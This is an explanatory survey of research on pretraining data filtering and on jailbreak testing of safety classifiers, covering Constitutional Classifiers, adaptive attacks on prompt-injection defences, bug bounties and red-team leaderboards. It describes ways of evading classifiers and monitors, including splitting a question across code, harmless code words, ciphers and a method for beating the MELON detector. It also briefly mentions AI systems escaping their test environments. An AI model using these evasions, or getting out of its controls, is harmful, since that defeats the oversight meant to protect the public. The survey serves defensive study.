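O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The two performed about equally well on ordinary questions. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the model's scores on dangerous biology rose, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. General articles could hardly have taught a model this much specialist biology, so the circuit-broken model must have had the knowledge in its weights all along.

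The researchers also attacked the models with adversarial fine-tuning. They trained each one on two passes through 24,453 papers about dangerous biology, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than models with other defences in almost every test. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect good training material. The WMDP questions and papers reportedly cost over $200,000 to put together, and those are only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

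Fine-tuning matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, but chatbot users can only send prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two prompt attacks. One put 16 worked questions and answers before the real question, and the other used computed strings of tokens. Given the 16 examples, the filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered one, but circuit breaking did better still. Against the computed strings, filtering did better on average than circuit breaking. The researchers had not trained their main models to chat or refuse, so these attacks tested whether a prompt could bring out hidden knowledge, not whether it could overcome a refusal.

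#### Knowledge in the prompt

Filtering gave no protection when the missing information was in the prompt, because the models could still use facts they hadn't learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract before each question, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well.

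Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the abstracts, so the two methods work well together. None of the defenses the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

They point out that a model with a search tool may add little to the danger, because the attacker could run the same search. This holds if the model only repeats what it finds. But a stronger model could do things a search engine doesn't, such as explain a difficult paper, combine it with others, and answer questions about what went wrong in the laboratory.

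The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology rather than just leaving it ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong facts and invented terms, then added the rewritten papers to the last stage of training. This didn't improve on filtering, and it raised the model's scores on several tests. They suspect that text resembling biology made the model better at guessing.

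### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models, one with that text and one without. They reported a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge, measured as the advantage over guessing on WMDP questions. Guessing scores 25%, and the models scored 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it, so the advantage fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

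It is hard to say why this filter removed a smaller share of the knowledge than the biology filter did. Chen and colleagues call their model medium-sized without giving its number of parameters, and they don't report how much text they removed. They covered more subjects and chose a threshold to leave useful abilities intact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. Chen and colleagues also don't mention dropping the questions that a model can answer without reading them, so some of the remaining 5.8 points may not be knowledge.

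Chen and colleagues tested six ways of detecting harmful documents, and the best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Running it on the whole corpus was too expensive, so they used a much smaller classifier and had Claude check what it flagged. With this check, filtering no longer reduced the model's harmful knowledge and even increased it slightly. They had measured accuracy on documents written by language models, and they suspect that real web pages were too different. A filter that does well on test documents may therefore fail to reduce a model's harmful knowledge.

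They left fine-tuning attacks and attempts to recover the knowledge through prompts to later work.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop each one. An article about growing lettuce in water may mention salmonella in one sentence. Dropping the article to remove that sentence wastes the rest, but keeping it leaves the sentence in the training data, and models learn from fragments. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them.

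In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a classifier labels each token and training skips the unwanted ones. In one version, the model reads the unwanted tokens as context but never learns to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford's models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to contain dangerous knowledge, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. On medical text, their largest model trained with placeholders did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

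The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. When asked to answer health questions in their own words, the models with token filtering produced sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A successful jailbreak of a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would look roughly like this, because the model would comply but give a worthless answer.

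Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers it took to bring each model up to the unfiltered model's level. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens against the placeholder method as against RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining, but only 1.5 times as many against document filtering. Document filtering was thus much less resistant than O'Brien and colleagues reported, although the two studies differ in subject, model sizes and measure of success. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining.

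#### Refusing what the model doesn't know

A model might need to understand a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The placeholder model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other questions no more than before. The model with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

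They suggest that the placeholder model's task was easy because it only had to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't. If so, it should be poor at distinctions within the missing subject, and probes of its activations did have difficulty separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to discuss vaccines but refuse to discuss making a virus more infectious would need that kind of distinction.

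The method also depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if set to remove far more text, but the models then got worse at everything.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote much of the harmful text instead of deleting it. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones with context and warnings. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into short moral lessons on the same subjects.

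They also inserted a special warning token throughout unsafe passages, at 5% of positions. The model learns to predict the token near harmful text. When it later generates an answer, the software can check the probability that the model assigns to the warning token coming next, and drop the half of the possible continuations where that probability is highest.

Their models had 1.7 billion parameters. Before any chat training, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%. After both had the same kind of safety training, both complied with almost none. Maini and colleagues then trained the models on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and repeated the test:

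| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens added | about 8% |

These are the attack success rates usually quoted for safety pretraining. They measure how well refusals survive when someone changes the model's weights, which is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. They don't measure jailbreaks in the sense of inputs that defeat a finished model. In the test closest to ordinary use, straight after safety training, the choice of pretraining text made almost no difference.

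Deleting all the unsafe text made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A five-point gap between two small models is weak evidence for that, since separate training runs can produce models with different weaknesses even on identical data. The improvement from adding text is much larger. However, the safety-pretrained models were trained on far more text about refusing and about harm than the ordinary ones, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit comes from teaching these things early or from teaching them more.

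The warning tokens give a somewhat better test of timing. When Maini and colleagues pretrained a model normally and introduced the tokens only in fine-tuning, about 30% of requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

This kind of labelling dates from 2023, when Korbak and colleagues scored pretraining text by human preferences and trained small models, of around 100 million parameters, with the scores attached. According to Maini and colleagues, these models produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences only in fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues object that such a model still learns the harmful material, so a jailbreak might bring it out. The same objection applies to warning tokens, and to rewritten pages insofar as they keep the original facts.

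#### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying how much of the training text showed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score, a measure of how often a model chooses the bad behaviour, from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

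This is the best evidence in these studies that pretraining text shapes how a model tends to act as well as what it knows. A model with better tendencies might be harder to jailbreak, but its choices in a test scenario don't show how it responds to a user trying to defeat its refusals.

### When toxic text helps

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the case for filtering. The researchers trained models with increasing amounts of toxic text. The models trained with more of it produced more toxic output at first, but they responded better to methods for reducing toxicity.

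The proposed explanation is that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly in its activations, so a later adjustment can reduce it without disturbing much else. With few examples, the pattern for toxicity overlaps with patterns for other things. Suppose an adjustment subtracts 1 unit along the direction for toxicity. If that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction for discussing racism, the adjustment also subtracts 0.6 units along the second direction, and the model becomes less able to discuss racism. If the similarity is only 0.1, the adjustment subtracts only 0.1 units there, so the developer can make it much stronger.

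*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* warns that too much toxic text in the training data may make toxicity harder to control again.

#### Two kinds of harm

O'Brien and colleagues think this result and their own are both right, because toxicity differs from knowledge of dangerous biology. Toxicity is a propensity, a way of behaving that needs no special information, so a model trained only on polite text can still form an insult from the words in that text. Knowledge of dangerous biology consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model trained without those documents can't easily fill in the missing facts.

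To check this, they attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They used 250 harmful requests and had GPT-4o grade whether the model complied and whether its answer would work. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was substantially more vulnerable to a common type of jailbreak in which the prompt contains examples of compliance.

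Rathi and Radford draw a compatible explanation from their refusal experiment. A model trained without medical text can treat unfamiliar words as a cue to refuse, but a model trained without toxic pages lacks that cue because it has seen nearly all the words in those pages in harmless sentences.

So the results probably don't conflict, but the distinction still rests on comparing experiments that differ in model size, corpus and method. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would mean removing toxic text from one copy of a corpus and dangerous knowledge from another, training the same model on each, giving both the same safety training, and attacking them with the same jailbreaks.

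If the distinction holds, many everyday jailbreaks depend on a model's propensity rather than its ability. Writing a message that tricks a pensioner into giving up a bank password requires knowledge of how banks address their customers and how people express urgency. A model can learn both from real letters and ordinary fiction. Removing every scam from the corpus might make the message slightly less polished, but the model would almost certainly still be able to write it.

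### What developers disclose

OpenAI stated in the documentation for its August 2025 open-weight models that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Fortune (2025) quotes this statement and interviews Stella Biderman, who worked on the biology experiment with O'Brien. She saw hints that OpenAI had also filtered the data for GPT-4o, but said the large AI companies "don't really tell you anything", which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

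O'Brien and colleagues found that by mid-2025 several developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or whether it worked. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers use basic filtering as part of their safety work.

This secrecy makes jailbreak tests harder to interpret. If an attacker gets a commercial model to comply with a request about a pathogen and the answer is vague, the model may lack the information or may still be withholding it. An outsider who doesn't know what the developer filtered from the training data has trouble telling which. The two cases call for different precautions, because a better jailbreak might extract more only if the model has the information.

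### What filtering leaves in place

The largest model of known size in the published experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest commercial models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they tested models only up to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses.

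The poisoning experiments described earlier give some reason to worry about this, because the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the corpus. A filter that misses a fixed share of harmful pages lets more of them through as the corpus grows. But the planted documents all taught one trivial response, whereas a working knowledge of virology requires many facts.

The biology filter was designed to keep ordinary textbooks, so a model that understands chemistry and cell biology well enough may also be able to infer some of what the removed specialist papers contained. The tests in these experiments mostly cover single facts, so they would not reveal this ability, and the models were too weak to have much of it. However, Rathi and Radford note that a model forced to reason its way to a dangerous answer writes out many steps, which gives a safety classifier more text in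 which to spot the problem.

Search tools raise the same difficulty more directly, as the test with abstracts showed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company which runs its own model could use this by keeping dual-use knowledge out of the weights and in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can access. Rathi and Radford similarly propose giving the public a filtered model and approved users a complete one. They estimate that a developer could add the missing material to the filtered model with fairly little compute, without training a new one from scratch.

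Neither arrangement would work well for software flaws. The biology project didn't try to remove hacking knowledge, and used papers on offensive cybersecurity as examples of text for its classifier to keep. Even if a developer filtered out tutorials on writing exploits, a model can learn to find flaws from ordinary code, bug reports and corrections, because finding a flaw means working out what a program does and noticing where that differs from what the programmer intended. Removing all of that text would ruin the model as a programming assistant. The request behind the Fable 5 dispute was, by Anthropic's account, essentially to read some code and fix what was wrong with it. To control a skill like this, the developer has to rely on refusals, classifiers and limits on who may use the model.

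## Tests of deployed systems and their safeguards

A safety classifier performs a narrower task than the model it protects, and its developer can retrain it for a new threat without changing that model. In the experiment described earlier, a simple program was enough to catch every use of the word "purple", but recognising instructions for a chemical weapon requires a trained model, which also makes mistakes.

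### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that Anthropic built to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training takes four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but prohibit help with buying restricted chemicals.
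2. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. Anthropic trains one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the model's output. It adds many harmless examples so that they don't learn to block everything.

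After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer there. This helps with a weakness of refusals, which often depend mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer of protection by replaying a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to 16% of the prompts and a safety-trained model to 14%, so safety training alone did very little against them. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rate for the unprotected model was low probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

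### Paid attackers and a public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it, though the figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400.

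An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. By that standard, none of the 113 reports the attackers submitted contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unprotected model, the most successful attacker had answered six questions across all of that attacker's reports.

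Many of the better attempts exploited the grader rather than the classifiers. Some attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that scored points because they were very long. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, few enough that the rise could be due to chance, but Sharma and colleagues found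 a more noticeable increase on harmless questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play, and innocent code words for dangerous chemicals.

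The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automated grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and retrain them against any jailbreaks those users had found.

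Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set universal jailbreaks as the goal, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because a novice making a weapon would need reliable help at many steps. Willison's objection still holds for an expert who needs help with only one step.

### The 2026 version

Anthropic's later tests found more weaknesses in the original design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight test questions at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attackers needed 27 hours on average to find one.

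Several attacks exploited the fact that each classifier checked only half of the exchange. An attacker could scatter pieces of a question through a long computer program and ask the model to reassemble them, so that the input classifier didn't flag the question. Or the attacker could have the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that didn't have the request.

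Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they screened all traffic with a lighter method and sent only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, a probe like those used to study role confusion screens the traffic by reading activations that Claude has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the software then combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

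Training the probe raised a difficulty. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. If training labels every token of that answer harmful and every token of the other harmless, the probe will learn to score the shared opening at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position t by

exp(z_t) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

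where z is the probe's raw score, averaged over 16 tokens. If the opening scores −4 and the instructions score 2, the instructions get about 99.8% of the weight, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts most of the weight on any passage that scores high, which discourages false alarms.

The probe also makes the system less exposed to the impossibility proofs discussed earlier, which concern filters that can't see inside the model.

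Here "serious vulnerability" means an attack that answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Added computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
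| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the counts of serious vulnerabilities are so small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and would reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own test of the older design gives 0.073%, which makes the difference much smaller.

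Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours of attacks. Paid attackers hadn't found one for the two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. So an unclaimed bounty may only mean that the best attackers weren't taking part.

### Attackers who adapt

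Many published defences have done well because they were tested against attacks fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of them with attacks designed for each defence. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Nasr and colleagues used automated attacks that run in a loop: software generates prompts, scores how well each works against the defence, keeps the most promising and revises them. In one version a language model writes the revisions, and in another the attacking model is trained on the scores. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers.

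| Defence | How it works | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by computer search | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injected instructions | Every case tested |
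| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent against injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers that look for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier that looks for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Attacker's task done with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

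Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For instance, the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

MELON detects prompt injections by running an agent twice, once on the user's task and once only to summarise what its tools returned. It flags an injection if the agent takes the same suspicious action in both runs. An attacker who knows this can include an instruction to ignore the injection when summarising. The agent then takes the malicious action only in the run on the user's task, so MELON doesn't flag it.

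A fixed test overstates safety because developers can prepare for it. If they train a defence to block 1,000 published prompts, none of those prompts will work in a test, but an attacker can write a new one. Training on known attacks helps against unfamiliar ones only if they are similar enough, and attackers look for attacks that differ from the known ones.

These results don't apply directly to the classifiers around Claude. Most of the 12 defences were meant for prompt injection, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly targeted jailbreaks. The detectors were mostly small models, much weaker than the ones Anthropic uses. Nasr and colleagues also allowed a great deal of computation and gave their search the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service could hide. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how difficult that would be.

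But the lesson does apply to Anthropic's 4.4% success rate, which comes from a fixed set of prompts. Sharma and colleagues made the test harder by adding 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training, but those prompts still couldn't change in response to a block. The bounty and the public challenge are better evidence, because people could try something else after a block. In the retests by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers together succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

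Commercial models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests. *aiXamine* (2026) scores resistance to jailbreaks out of 100, using fixed prompts as well as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works:

| Model | Fixed jailbreak prompts | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | 96.8 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |

Someone who saw only the fixed test would think all four were about equally safe. But PAIR dates from 2023, so a high score on it may partly reflect training against a familiar method.

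### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI also used fixed attacks, but a much greater variety of them. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester put together another 500. The targets were Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

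The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half moved on to 24 requests, and those that again worked on at least half moved on to all 72. To count as universal, an attack had to reach FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold in this last stage.

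| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual prices.

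Newer models aren't always safer. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it was as weak or weaker in the other four domains. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks in this test either.

#### What "none" means

Random sampling can miss many working attacks. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be over 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 estimate has a similar limitation, because it is a statistical lower bound that depends on how many attacks the testers tried.

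The grading was also strict. FAR.AI's automated grader missed 24% of the jailbreaks that human judges considered successful and wrongly counted 2% of failures as successes. If those error rates applied equally to every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The error rates probably vary between attacks, but some techniques that worked on most requests could easily have missed the threshold.

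The test left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the most robust models. One of these is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method published in 2026. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues, all at Anthropic, call it the strongest jailbreak against deployed classifiers and report that it evades them almost perfectly. They also found that jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's benchmark performance by only 7.7% on average, so a developer can't count on a jailbreak making a model much less capable.

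FAR.AI's attacks also resemble the ones Anthropic trains on, because both combine public techniques. A good score therefore shows that Anthropic has covered the known methods well, but it is weaker evidence of how well it has covered new ones.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested adaptive attacks, which software generates and refines according to the model's responses. The most effective method succeeded on 5.0% of harmful requests to Fable 5 and 8.5% to Opus 4.8. The figure for the newer Fable 5.1 was 8.8%, but the study used a different attacking model for it, so the comparison is weak.

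These rates are compatible with FAR.AI's result, because different attacks can succeed on 5% of requests without any single attack working on three quarters of the requests in a domain. The study describes even the best models as "reliably breakable", which seems too strong when its best method failed on more than nine requests in ten. But that failure rate wouldn't protect against an attacker who needed only one of the requests that worked.

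### How long it takes an expert

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated leading models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but doing so took increasing amounts of expert time for some models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the increase at roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

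In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Protection improved unevenly: jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. General capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097), and Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

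No developer has shown that its system is immune to jailbreaks. AISI's finding doesn't cover Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out later, but as Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence doesn't prove that it can't be broken. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

There is fairly good evidence that the best-defended systems have become harder to jailbreak. AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic measured different things, and all found large increases in difficulty or large gaps between models. But seven hours is only one working day, and the person who finds a universal jailbreak can give it to others who couldn't have found it. It remains useful until the developer notices and blocks it.

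Developers have also concentrated their defences on a few subjects. Someone who wants a message to trick a pensioner out of a bank password doesn't have to get past a classifier for chemical weapons, so a jailbreak would probably take closer to the 10 minutes Davies gives for other harmful content than to 7 hours.

If several models could do what an attacker wants, the attacker can also choose the one that is cheapest to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak that gets Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks at $24. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 protect the public only from abilities that less protected models don't have.

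### Misuse outside the laboratory

People have used AI models in serious crimes, but public accounts often don't establish whether they needed a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues cite the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 after using AI to plan the explosion, a study of how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses AI models, and a state-backed cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. They also cite a Florida lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped people plan mass shootings. A model may have refused some of these users until they disguised their requests, or it may have answered plain questions that looked innocent.

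Reports of cyberattacks have the same gap. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but doesn't identify the models or report whether the attackers got past any safeguards. They could have used an open model that had been trained to stop refusing requests.

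In a test that AISI reported in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network of a fictional company. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help. AISI had spent five months building the test and said the models solved it the first time it was used. The usual safeguards were off, so the result shows what a successful jailbreak might unlock, but the test did not measure how hard one would be to find. AISI calls the result a conservative estimate of the models' abilities, though the network had no human defenders, which presumably made the attack easier.

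CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* attributes recent, widely reported escapes by AI systems from their test environments to cybersecurity evaluations run with the guardrails off. These escapes weren't jailbreaks, because nobody had to defeat a refusal or a classifier.

Claims of jailbreaks on social media are harder to assess. A screenshot of an alarming answer doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether the method would work on another request. Even the graders in Anthropic's bounty gave high scores to long technical answers that Sharma and colleagues considered much less useful than they looked. Forums are still a good source of ideas for attacks. FAR.AI took many of its techniques from them but rewrote the prompts, because developers tend to block the exact wording once it spreads.

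### What outsiders can't check

Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system because publishing exactly how a classifier works would help people get past it. Timm and colleagues removed details of their successful attacks, since a working universal jailbreak would help criminals. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers. Some independent experts can therefore check the work, but everyone else has to rely on the totals.

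Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's classifiers comes from Anthropic, which chose the questions, the graders and the rules for what counted as a universal jailbreak. Outside groups have tested versions of the system, and Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for doing so. But they don't report each group's results, apart from the footnote about experts who broke the two-stage system. A reader can't tell who those experts were, how long they took, or whether their attacks would work on the final version.

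It is also unclear how often jailbreaks succeed in ordinary use. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final classifiers flagged 0.05% of Claude traffic over a month, but not how many harmful answers got through. Anthropic may not know, since a jailbreak that the classifiers miss doesn't trigger an alert.
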